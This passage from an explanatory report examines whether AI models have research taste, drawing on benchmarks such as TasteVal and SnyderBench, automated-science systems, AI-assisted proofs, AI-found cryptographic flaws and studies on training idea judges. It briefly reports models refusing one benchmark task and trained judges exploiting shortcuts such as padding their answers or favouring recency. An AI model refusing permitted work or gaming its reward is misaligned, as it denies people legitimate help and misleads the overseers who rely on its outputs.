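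If an expert needs 20 H100-hours to reach a certain score, a model with a multiplier of 2.3 needs about 8.7 (20 / 2.3), and one with a multiplier of 0.5 needs 40.

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. They count all 40 hours for the weaker attempt, but only the time taken to reach that score for the stronger one. They take the geometric mean over attempts and tasks, so a model that is four times as efficient as the expert on one task and a quarter as efficient on another gets 1, rather than the 2.1 an ordinary average would give.

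This comparison fails for a model too weak to reach the score of the expert's first submission. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with a reference of about its own age, which may be GPT-4, Claude Opus 5 or the experts, and convert the results to a common scale. If a new model is twice as efficient as its reference, and the reference is 1.2 times as efficient as the experts, the new model scores 2.4. The newest models' scores are partly indirect comparisons with people.

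| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score (naive baseline = 0, expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 did best, and its 95 percent confidence interval, 1.15 to 4.37, is the only one in the table entirely above the experts' baseline of 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary greatly between them. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one task, but scoring all the models on the other seven made little difference.

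Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single score. Between 2023 and December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every three months, a rate that would make it 16 times as large after a year. The interval for this recent doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, so annual growth could be anywhere from about fivefold to more than a hundredfold.

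### Why final scores show no acceleration

The other measure in the table places a model's final score on a scale where a deliberately weak submission gets 0 and the best expert gets 1, regardless of how quickly the model got its result. By this measure, performance has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear change of pace.

The two measures can give different results because improvements get harder to find. Suppose one battery researcher's best material scores 90 for conductivity after 20 days and 100 after 40. A colleague's best material scores 100 after 20 days and 110 after 40. The colleague reached 100 in half the time, a multiplier of 2, but the final score was only 10 percent higher.

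TasteVal's results fit this explanation. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose about ninefold and the final score roughly tripled. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold, but the final score rose only 63 percent. Weak models are on the steep part of the curve, where the score rises quickly with computing time. Near the experts' level the curve is flatter, so even a small gain in score is equivalent to many hours of computing. Some of the apparent acceleration since December 2025 may therefore reflect the models' position on the curve rather than faster progress in their judgment.

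The compute multiplier is still informative for a group that can run only a few experiments and cares how much it learns from each one. If the group's work resembled TasteVal, Opus 5.5 would cut the number of experiments it needs by more than half. The final scores matter more for a group that needs a result no expert could get, and Opus 5.5 is only modestly ahead on those.

### How the models got ahead

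The best models did not always work the way good researchers do. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to luck. In the battery laboratory, the equivalent would be choosing a material because it conducts 3 percent better, when two samples of the same material can differ by 5 percent.

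Experts also usually changed one thing at a time and abandoned more experiments partway through. They proposed about 49 experiments per attempt, compared with 24 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 may have needed more than half as much evidence, though, because one experiment can include several training runs, and Fable 5.1 often bundled runs this way.

Thinking for longer seems to help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 write at length between experiments, it began to record numerical predictions and decide in advance what result would make it stop. Its efficiency rose by about 38 percent, though the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no gain. The total cost rose by 53 percent.

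Even so, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost only $282 on average, including computing, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123. Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to find the best prompts and tools, and they think that models could do considerably better with the same budget as the experts. The multiplier of 2.3 may therefore understate what a well-funded team could get from Opus 5.5 on these tasks.

None of this required much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model search the literature to classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Weaker attempts mostly adjusted known recipes, while stronger ones more often combined published methods or modified one. None of these submissions contained an invented component, nor did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts.

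The experts did not invent anything either. About 72 percent of their submissions combined published methods, 20 percent adjusted a known recipe and 8 percent modified a method. TasteVal shows that current models can match good researchers at this kind of work, but it provides little evidence about how they compare when a problem requires a new idea. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the trend could slow if further gains require more originality.

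### Can the models foresee the results?

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result does not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this ability with 1,173 experiments that people and models had proposed in four of the tasks. Each tested model read an experiment and the scores of earlier ones from the same attempt, then predicted the new experiment's score.

Because the tasks use different scales, Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between earlier scores:

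scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| / average earlier change

If scores have typically moved by 2 points and the prediction is off by 1, the scaled error is 0.5. Always predicting that the next score will equal the last one gives an average scaled error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because training the same model twice can produce different scores.

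Models have closed about half of the gap between 0.61 and 0.21. If the trend continues, they will close 90 percent of it by October 2030, with an interval from October 2029 to December 2031. The estimated limit of 0.21 leaves out differences in how the coding agent might implement the same description, so models may already be closer to the limit than they appear.

Forecasting has thus improved much more slowly than efficiency. Perhaps models have become better at learning from results but not much better at predicting them. The forecasting test is also stricter than choosing experiments requires. A battery researcher choosing between two materials only needs to know which will conduct better, even if their estimates of both conductivities are badly wrong. The 2030 date is therefore a poor guide to when models will choose experiments well, and they already do so on these tasks.

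### Choosing the next step in real research

TasteVal's tasks are tidy, but Anthropic has also made a comparison using its own researchers' everyday work. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had temporarily led a session with Claude off course. The sessions took place from January to March 2026 and involved open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing.

Several Claude models saw only the work up to a given moment in a research session and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real.

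But Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher could have done better. When it tested 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. This shows that the judge did not simply favor other Claude models.

A model that replaced the researcher would face both kinds of moment. If Mythos Preview makes the better choice 64 percent of the time when the researcher's move has room for improvement and 20 percent of the time when it doesn't, it would beat the researcher more than half the time only if at least 68 percent of the researcher's moves had room for improvement. Few good researchers are likely to go wrong that often. A model would be more useful as a second opinion, especially if it could recognize when the researcher was already on the right track.

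Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to predict where they would have led. The comparison is therefore some evidence that newer models make more sensible suggestions, but weaker evidence that following them would have saved time. It also covers only steps within an investigation that a person had already decided to pursue. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals, which is the work Anthropic gives its most senior staff.

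### Better designs for less interesting questions

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked models to choose the question as well. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics, with an important question and a design that could answer it. Each model tried 15 times, which produced more than 260 usable proposals in total.

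Hall and Myers call the test SnyderBench, after Hall's adviser, the political economist Jim Snyder. The models read summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. AI graders and PhD candidates in American politics compared the models' proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. For each pair, they chose the design that would answer its own question more convincingly. They separately chose the proposal that would teach them more about something important, assuming nobody knew the answers yet.

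Early models designed studies badly. They often proposed comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, although such states usually differ in many other ways. Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9 percent of the time. Since January 2026, graders have preferred the designs of nearly all the leading models from both companies to Snyder's more often than not. These newer models look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule separates otherwise similar groups, such as candidates who barely won an election and those who barely lost.

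Graders generally considered the newest models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's, even when they preferred the models' designs.

Neither result fairly compares the models with Snyder as a working researcher. Many of the papers are decades old, and the models could draw on what political scientists have since learned about research design. Snyder also had to find data and finish the studies, while a model's proposal only had to sound convincing. Si and colleagues found that AI ideas lost much of their appeal once researchers tried them, and the same might happen to some of these designs.

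The comparison of questions has a different bias. Hall and Myers compared Snyder's highly cited papers, the work from his long career that other researchers found most useful, with every usable proposal the models made. Snyder presumably also had less interesting ideas that he never published. A model that produced one excellent question and 14 dull ones would do poorly on average.

The human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers conclude that it is hard to see how a model could outperform people when there is no clear target. They also wonder whether people value a research question partly because a person came up with it. That cannot easily explain the models' losses here, because the graders did not know who had written each question.

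Disagreement does not explain the losses either, because graders who chose at random would have preferred the models' questions about half the time. Graders could still share a weak preference. If each grader independently has a 60 percent chance of choosing Snyder's question, Snyder will win 60 percent of the comparisons, but two graders will agree on only 52 percent of the pairs (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52), which is close to chance. SnyderBench can therefore show that models' questions tend to be less appealing, even if it cannot reliably identify which individual questions are good.

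### What separates an experiment from a question

Someone choosing an experiment in TasteVal knows what counts as success and soon learns whether the choice was good, because scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. A typical attempt by a leading model includes more than 20 experiments. Research questions have no such score, and colleagues may never agree on whether an answer was worth having.

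Jaffe and Sherburn also tested models without a clear measure of success. They altered four tasks by removing the practice scores and not telling the models how the final score would be calculated, so the models had to guess what mattered and build their own tests. The compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had not tried the altered tasks and might have struggled too, so the lower multipliers may understate how well the models compare with people on such tasks.

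Opus 5 often looked for public data similar to what it predicted the final test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, which was often a poor guide to the final test. Deciding what to measure falls between choosing an experiment and choosing a question, and the difference suggests that newer models are getting better at it.

Tests of how well models choose research questions have to rely on substitutes for a measured result, such as the citations in *TastyBench* or the expert opinions that Baig and colleagues collected. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more thorough approach, in which people who have spent months on a question evaluate an AI agent's attempt to answer it. These reviewers know the subject far better than a grader who reads a short proposal, but they also know that an AI system wrote the paper and may prefer their own approach.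 The study covered only two papers. Because people gave the agents their questions, even this method mainly tests how well agents pursue a question.

The distinction between choosing problems and choosing experiments has a large effect on forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project built to estimate when AI will surpass people, the median date for superintelligent AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that models improve as fast at choosing problems as at choosing experiments. SnyderBench gives some reason to doubt that, since models' experimental design improved sharply in 2026 while their choice of questions still lagged behind.

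People who want a weapon already have their goal, so what they need from a model is closer to what TasteVal measures, a series of experiments that lead toward a fixed result. But they usually couldn't check their progress with a score that arrives in ten minutes. The drop in the altered tasks suggests that without such quick feedback, a model could be considerably less useful to them but would still be of some use.

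## What have AI systems discovered, and who chose the problem?

TasteVal and SnyderBench use tasks designed as tests, but AI systems have also contributed to real discoveries in medicine and especially in mathematics. A discovery is good evidence of a model's research taste only if the model, rather than a person, chose the question or picked the promising idea. How people checked the result also matters, because a model with poor judgment can still succeed where its mistakes are easy to find and discard.

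### How an automated scientist works

Most systems that automate research repeatedly propose hypotheses, rank them, test the best ones and revise their ideas based on the results. The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university researchers introduced in August 2024, did this for machine learning.

People gave the system a topic and a small working program, such as one that trains a language model. An AI model proposed changes to the program and rated each idea for interest, novelty and feasibility. It searched a database of papers to remove ideas already published. A coding tool then made the changes and ran up to five rounds of experiments, using the results of each round to plan the next. The system then wrote a paper and an AI reviewer scored it, all for less than $15.

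The first version of Sakana's AI Scientist was bad at ranking ideas. An independent test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025), found that the system often mistook well-known techniques for new ones, and that 42 percent of its experiments failed because of coding errors.

A second version, released in 2025, no longer needed a starting program. It explored several lines of experiment at once and continued the ones that looked best. With the organizers' agreement, Sakana submitted three papers written by the system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One paper, which reported that a proposed method had not helped, scored an average of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance. Sakana withdrew it as planned.

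The system produced a small study good enough for a workshop, but workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does. Sakana's staff also made the final choice of which three papers to submit.

The AI Scientist's 2026 *Nature* paper reports that the AI reviewer gave higher scores to papers produced with newer underlying models. But the reviewer grades finished papers, so the higher scores could come from better coding and writing as much as from better ideas.

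### Drug candidates that worked in the laboratory

Google's AI co-scientist applies the same steps to biomedicine, where testing an idea usually means an experiment on living cells. One group of AI agents proposes hypotheses while others criticize, compare and refine them. The system ranks the hypotheses in a tournament with Elo ratings. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score against B is

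E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is A's expected score, and K sets how much one match counts. Two hypotheses with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, so with K = 32 the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. A hypothesis rated 200 points above its opponent should win about 76 percent of the time.

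A high rating means only that the AI judges preferred a hypothesis, so someone still has to test it. Thakur (2026), in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*, explains that researchers set the system's goals and choose which proposals to test.

The co-scientist proposed existing medicines and other compounds as possible treatments for acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Researchers tested some of them on four leukemia cell lines and one noncancerous line. One compound was most active against one leukemia line and weaker against two others. In a separate study, researchers tested 25 drugs on miniature livers grown from human cells, looking for ways to reduce scarring. Two of the three drugs the co-scientist had recommended from one class showed significant effects.

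The main dispute is over how much of this was new. Steven O'Reilly of the British biotechnology company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* in 2025 that the liver drugs were already well known to reduce scarring. If so, the experiments confirmed that the system chose sensible drugs, but not that it discovered anything about them.

A similar argument followed the co-scientist's most publicized success. Human Progress' *Google builds AI co-scientist tool to speed up research* describes how the system reached the same conclusion as researchers at Imperial College London about how antibiotic resistance spreads. The researchers had not yet published that conclusion, but *New Scientist* reported that they had published an important part of the answer in 2023 and had given that paper to the system. José Penadés, who led the research, said that all the pieces were already in print and that the system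 had put them together.

Combining published findings can take skill, and scientists make many discoveries that way. Anthropic's testers also found Mythos 5 good at this, so the Imperial case does not show that the co-scientist can go beyond recombination. The researchers had also chosen a question they knew had an interesting answer, an assurance that a scientist starting a project does not have.

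Robin, a system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, made more of the decisions itself. Researchers asked it about dry age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. Robin proposed helping certain eye cells clear away debris. After the first experiments, it recommended measuring which genes had become more active in the treated cells. The researchers found a gene involved in moving fats out of cells, which gave them another lead. Robin then suggested two more drug candidates, including ripasudil.

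People chose the disease and did the laboratory work, but Robin chose the general approach and several of the next steps. Those choices take tactical taste, and the experiments gave real feedback on them. The novelty is again debatable, because doctors in Japan were already using ripasudil to treat glaucoma, another eye disease, and scientists had studied similar drugs in the same type of cell. Robin's contribution was connecting these facts to a new use.

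Nobody yet knows whether any of these drugs will help patients. The results come from projects that worked well enough to publish, so they do not show how often the systems' suggestions fail. A team without an expert would need to know that failure rate, because it would have to choose among the suggestions itself.

### Famous problems in mathematics

AI systems have made far more important discoveries in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the six months that ended in November 2026. In May, an OpenAI model resolved a fairly well-known conjecture about distances between points. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and in October it released 706 significant results at once.

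On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check step by step. The next day, independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers and confirmed that every step was valid.

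Choosing this problem took no taste, because it was the most famous in mathematics. Finding an approach was much harder, and Alpöge and Claude shared that work. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he steered the project toward the right way to extend them. Claude then took the work into areas of mathematics that he had not mastered. It also suggested an important feature of the argument that Alpöge expects to astonish other mathematicians.

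This is strong evidence that current models can contribute ideas as well as labor. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that people prize such problems partly because solving them probably requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. He later speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong records gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. These estimates were far off, which is a reason to be cautious about predicting how long a lack of ideas will hold models back.

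But Alpöge's own taste mattered, and a beginner with the same model might have gone nowhere. He praised people at OpenAI for their taste in choosing problems. While building on one of their results, he realized that the Navier–Stokes problem was within reach. Recognizing that a famous problem has become solvable is a part of strategic taste that experts still supply. Williams adds that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to know yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

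People seem to have played a smaller part in OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. If a method multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n^ω steps for large n, ω is its exponent. The method taught in school has an exponent of 3. No method can have an exponent below 2, because the answer alone contains n² numbers. Many researchers expected that clever methods could get arbitrarily close to 2.

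Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that how quickly the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size had been a central question in its field for more than fifty years. On November 24, OpenAI released a 111-page paper, written by an internal model, proving that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Doubling the size of the matrices therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 (2^2.25), compared with 8 for the method taught in school and 4 if the exponent were 2.

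This question was also famous, but the answer contradicted what many experts believed. Bao and colleagues had found that models from 2024 and 2025 rarely proposed that an expected effect was absent. But the matrix result shows that a newer model can reach a conclusion its field did not expect, at least when it has a precise question and a reliable way to check the answer.

Outside researchers have also examined the work. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) describes the faster method that OpenAI released in October. Go Check Yourself, a group that audits mathematical results, rebuilt the Lean proof from the November paper and confirmed it with two separate checkers (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

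The same paper contains another result that may be just as important. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, writes that the model first had to show how hard it is to tell whether every item in a list is different. Earlier researchers had only shown that, for ordinary logic circuits, the work must grow at least in proportion to the list's length, and the model proved that it must grow faster. By Faisal's account, two outside mathematicians noticed this after publication and nobody at OpenAI had. *Go Check Yourself* then supplied a machine-checked link to ordinary circuits, which OpenAI's Lean proof had left out.

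If Faisal is right, the model proved something that experts had wanted for decades but didn't make its importance clear to the people who published it. That would be a lapse in research taste, but OpenAI's staff could equally be at fault, and a single oversight is weak evidence of how well the model judges importance in general.

In early December, OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that two spaces have the same topology if their points can be matched continuously in both directions. They are the same in a stricter sense if the matching can also be smooth, with no sharp corners or sudden changes of direction. The conjecture held that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also the same as that sphere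 in the stricter sense. One counterexample is enough to disprove it, and Lean has checked a proof that one exists. The papers also conclude that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but the Lean proof does not cover that claim.

The papers contain two proofs of the main result. According to *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026), one follows a research program that Morrison helped develop and uses tools that Morrison and two colleagues had defined. For that proof, the model did not have to identify a promising general approach, because mathematicians had already published one and argued for it. The Lean proof uses the other approach.

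All these problems had been famous for decades and mathematicians already agreed they were worth solving, so the results don't show that a model can identify an important problem nobody has posed. They do show that models can find successful approaches to some of the hardest questions people have asked, which is more relevant to the weapons question than the models' results on SnyderBench.

### A record search that used a human idea

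In another recent success, the most important idea came from humans twenty years earlier. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Mathematicians are especially interested in solutions where x and y are both fractions. On some curves, a few starting points generate all of these solutions, and the curve's rank is roughly the number of independent starting points needed. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

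Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* follows the search for curves of higher rank. Noam Elkies of Harvard found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun raised the record to 29 in 2024. In August 2026, Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff, in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, writes that Claude took only days to beat the previous record. Since then, people using AI have found thousands more curves of rank at least 30, and the record is now 32.

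All the new curves were found with a technique Elkies introduced in 2006, which slices a particular surface in the right way to produce promising candidates. Samuel Li, a chip engineer and amateur mathematician, later found several other surfaces that work about as well. He estimates that he and others have searched about 10 billion billion curves. They have found three of rank at least 32.

No laboratory could work with a success rate that low, but a mathematician can run the search on computers and check a record by confirming that the listed points lie on the curve and are independent. The record therefore shows how much people can achieve with a good human idea and AI's help, but it is weak evidence that the models produced good ideas of their own.

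Whether ranks have a limit is still unknown, and the mathematician Blair Butler thinks any progress will take a new idea. Lewis Combes, who works with Butler, half expected someone to show off an unpublished method by setting a record every week after August. That did not happen, and he sees no sign that any person or AI has such a method.

### Weaknesses in widely used cryptography

New results from AI can also directly affect security. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they existed before the models did.

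The companies say the public faces no immediate threat. They told the US government promptly, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. Both now plan to move their own systems to newer standards without these weaknesses by mid-2027, instead of several years from now. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

People set the goal here, since both companies deliberately test what their models can do in cryptography. The companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models came up with the attacks or mostly worked out ideas that experts suggested. Britain's cybersecurity agency did confirm, however, that the discovery is new and valid, as *The Record* reported in December.

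Some types of result are easier to check than others. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's commentary on findings from July, points out that some attacks finish within hours, so a researcher can share the code for anyone to run. Subtler improvements are harder to verify. A machine-checked proof helps, but an expert may still have to confirm that the theorem describes the real system correctly.

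An attacker in cryptography doesn't need to find an interesting question, because everyone knows which systems matter. The cryptographic findings therefore show that models can help produce new and dangerous knowledge even if they are poor at choosing research questions. They don't establish this for biology, where ideas are much harder to check.

### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

Biomedical researchers have begun to ask how AI could make comparable progress under these conditions. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) contrast biomedicine with mathematics, where a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and check each at almost no cost. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and usually answers only part of the question. They envision AI systems that keep revising hypotheses as results arrive, while scientists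 still choose which experiments to run. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate AI-generated ideas.

Many scientists already have more ideas than they can test. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights*. Gamble (2026) reports the main results in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. On average, the researchers said AI saved them about seven hours a week. Forty-one percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years.

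Nearly a quarter of the researchers named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, and the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Among researchers who saved time with AI, nearly half spent more than a quarter of the time they saved checking the AI's work.

As the backlog of untested ideas grows, choosing which to test becomes more important. Suppose the battery group can test five materials a week and used to propose five a week, so it could test them all. If AI raises the number of proposals to 20 a week, the backlog grows by 15 a week and reaches 780 after a year. The group can now test only a quarter of its ideas, so whether it gains anything from the extra ones depends on how well it chooses.

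The survey did not measure the quality of the untested hypotheses, though Codreanu suspects that many are plausible enough to consider. Laboratories mainly need to run more experiments if most of the hypotheses are good. If most are bad, they mainly need better judgment about which to discard, and a longer list may make their work harder. Si and colleagues found that AI ideas lost much of their appeal once researchers tried them, which is a reason to take seriously the possibility that most are bad.

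AI may also be affecting which projects scientists choose. Most of the researchers surveyed said it had broadened research agendas and made their fields more ambitious, yet about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. A scientist who uses AI to combine ideas from several fields could honestly report both. These are researchers' impressions, and the survey did not compare their projects with those of similar scientists who worked without AI.

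## Can research judgment be trained, and does it carry over between fields?

A laboratory with more hypotheses than it can test would gain a lot from a model that had learned to pick the good ones. Developers improve models' mathematics and coding by letting them attempt many problems and rewarding the attempts that pass an automatic check. Research taste has no such check, so it is unclear whether similar training would work.

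### Why taste looks hard to train

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how AI could come to automate its own development. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, divides AI research into selecting experiments and implementing them. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected selection to be harder to automate. AI has plenty of code to learn from, and a computer can test whether a program works, but it is harder to check whether a piece of research contributed much to its field.

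The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* says that researchers develop taste through long immersion in a community and struggle to write it down. Feedback on their taste is also noisy, because even people with good taste are often wrong. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* notes that some staff at AI companies are especially good at choosing experiments, but that the process is still very unreliable.

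Suppose 30 percent of one battery researcher's projects succeed and 20 percent of a colleague's. Each would have to finish about 150 projects before the difference was twice its standard error. Few researchers finish that many in a career, so a researcher can't learn much from their own record of successes and failures.

A model can train on thousands of researchers' records at once, which is the best reason to think that research taste is an ordinary skill that can be learned from data. Anthropic compares research taste to explaining why a joke is funny or solving linguistic riddles, which AI systems also could not do at first but later learned.

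### Training a small model on measured results

In May 2026, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan tested this in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They collected methods from public leaderboards, which rank AI systems by their scores on a shared test, and had a language model describe each method without its results. This produced 11,488 pairs of ideas, all for language tasks. The right answer for each pair was the higher-scoring idea. They checked the 869 test pairs by hand and used the rest for training.

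The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model got right. The last column covers 705 pairs from other areas of machine learning, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules.

| Model | Language tasks | Other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 25.3 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 77.1 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 48.4 |
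| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 30.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 56.5 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5, no extra training | 61.1 | 46.0 |

Wen and colleagues' study counted a model as right on a pair of ideas only if it picked the better idea in both orders of presentation. Under this rule, a model that guesses afresh each time scores 25 percent, so a score of 30 percent is slightly better than that kind of guessing. A model that always picks the first idea scores zero, and one that guesses once per pair and sticks to its guess scores 50 percent.

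The study's summary combines Llama 3.1's starting figure of 30 percent with Qwen3-8B's final figure of 77.1 percent. Llama 3.1 reached only 56.5 percent. Qwen3-8B started at 20 percent, or 25 percent if it could reason before answering.

Part of the improvement came from learning to ignore the order in which the ideas appeared. After training, the models gave the same answer in both orders on more than 85 percent of the test pairs. But consistency alone could not have raised a guessing model's accuracy above 50 percent, so Qwen3-8B must also have learned something about which ideas work.

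Supervised fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on examples with the right answers attached. Here the model read a research goal and two ideas and gave each possible answer a probability. Training then adjusted its parameters to reduce the loss:

loss = −log P(right answer)

The model's loss depends only on the probability it gives the right answer, so it doesn't have to explain its choice. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 50 percent and 0.11 at 90 percent.

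In reinforcement learning, the model made four attempts at each pair, writing out its reasoning before choosing. A right answer earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3, with small adjustments for format. Training made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If one attempt in four is right, the average is −1.5, so the right attempt is 4.5 points above it and the others are 1.5 below. If all four are right or all wrong, the answers score the same, so the model learns nothing from them.

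This method reached 71.35 percent after a short round of fine-tuning on explanations taken from papers. It scored lower than supervised fine-tuning alone, but people could read the model's reasons. Those reasons are not always informative. One version, trained without the explanations, scored about 73 percent even though it stopped giving reasons and later padded its answers with a few repeated sentences. Another sometimes preferred an idea for being more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

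The small model's win over GPT-5 mostly shows the value of thousands of relevant examples, which GPT-5 did not have. Mule and colleagues have also not tested whether their model would help researchers choose from a long list of new ideas. Most of the trained versions favored newer ideas on the easiest pairs, a shortcut that would not help in choosing between two untried ideas.

### Can a trained judge teach a model to have better ideas?

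Tong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to predict which of two papers would receive more citations, using data from about 720,000 pairs. Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B, a larger model than Mule and colleagues used, from 69.7 to 82.7 percent. The trained model was about as accurate on papers from 2025, after its training data ended.

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 percent without this training. The results in *TastyBench* were poor, but that test used older models and a narrow set of reasonably well-cited papers. Tong and colleagues chose pairs of papers with clearly different citation counts, which are easier to tell apart.

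They then used a trained judge to teach other models to propose ideas. A model wrote several follow-up ideas for a paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. After training, the larger model's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5 percent of the time.

Three AI models judged those comparisons, and nobody carried out the ideas, so the training may mainly have taught the model to write ideas that AI judges like. The method would be more powerful with a judge that could predict experimental results, because a model could then practice proposing ideas without waiting for experiments to be run.

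### Does judgment carry over between fields?

There are few direct tests. The clearest is another experiment by Tong and colleagues, who trained some judges only on computer science papers and tested them on other fields. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-30B.

| Field | Before training | Trained on computer science | Trained on all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 73.4 | 82.7 | 83.5 |
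| Mathematics | 79.9 | 83.3 | 89.7 |
| Physics | 64.4 | 70.9 | 81.2 |
| Other fields | 63.9 | 71.2 | 77.4 |

When trained only on computer science, the model improved in other fields by between a third and just over half as much as when it was trained on all fields. An older model, Qwen2.5-32B, improved about equally outside computer science with either kind of training. Some of this transfer may again come from learning to answer consistently, which helps in any field.

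These judges also learned to predict popularity. Papers with broadly useful methods may attract citations in every field, so a model could apply a pattern learned in computer science to physics without being able to predict the result of a physics experiment.

The evidence for transfer is weaker in the study by Mule and colleagues, which used measured results. Their fine-tuned Qwen3-8B beat GPT-5 by 16 points on language tasks but only matched it in other areas of machine learning. The version trained with reinforcement learning kept a lead of about 2 points there. GPT-5's score also fell by 15 points, so the pairs from other areas were probably harder. But the models scored only 46 to 48 percent on those pairs, and a model that guessed and stuck to its guesses would have scored 50 percent, so this is not good evidence that any of them could predict the results.

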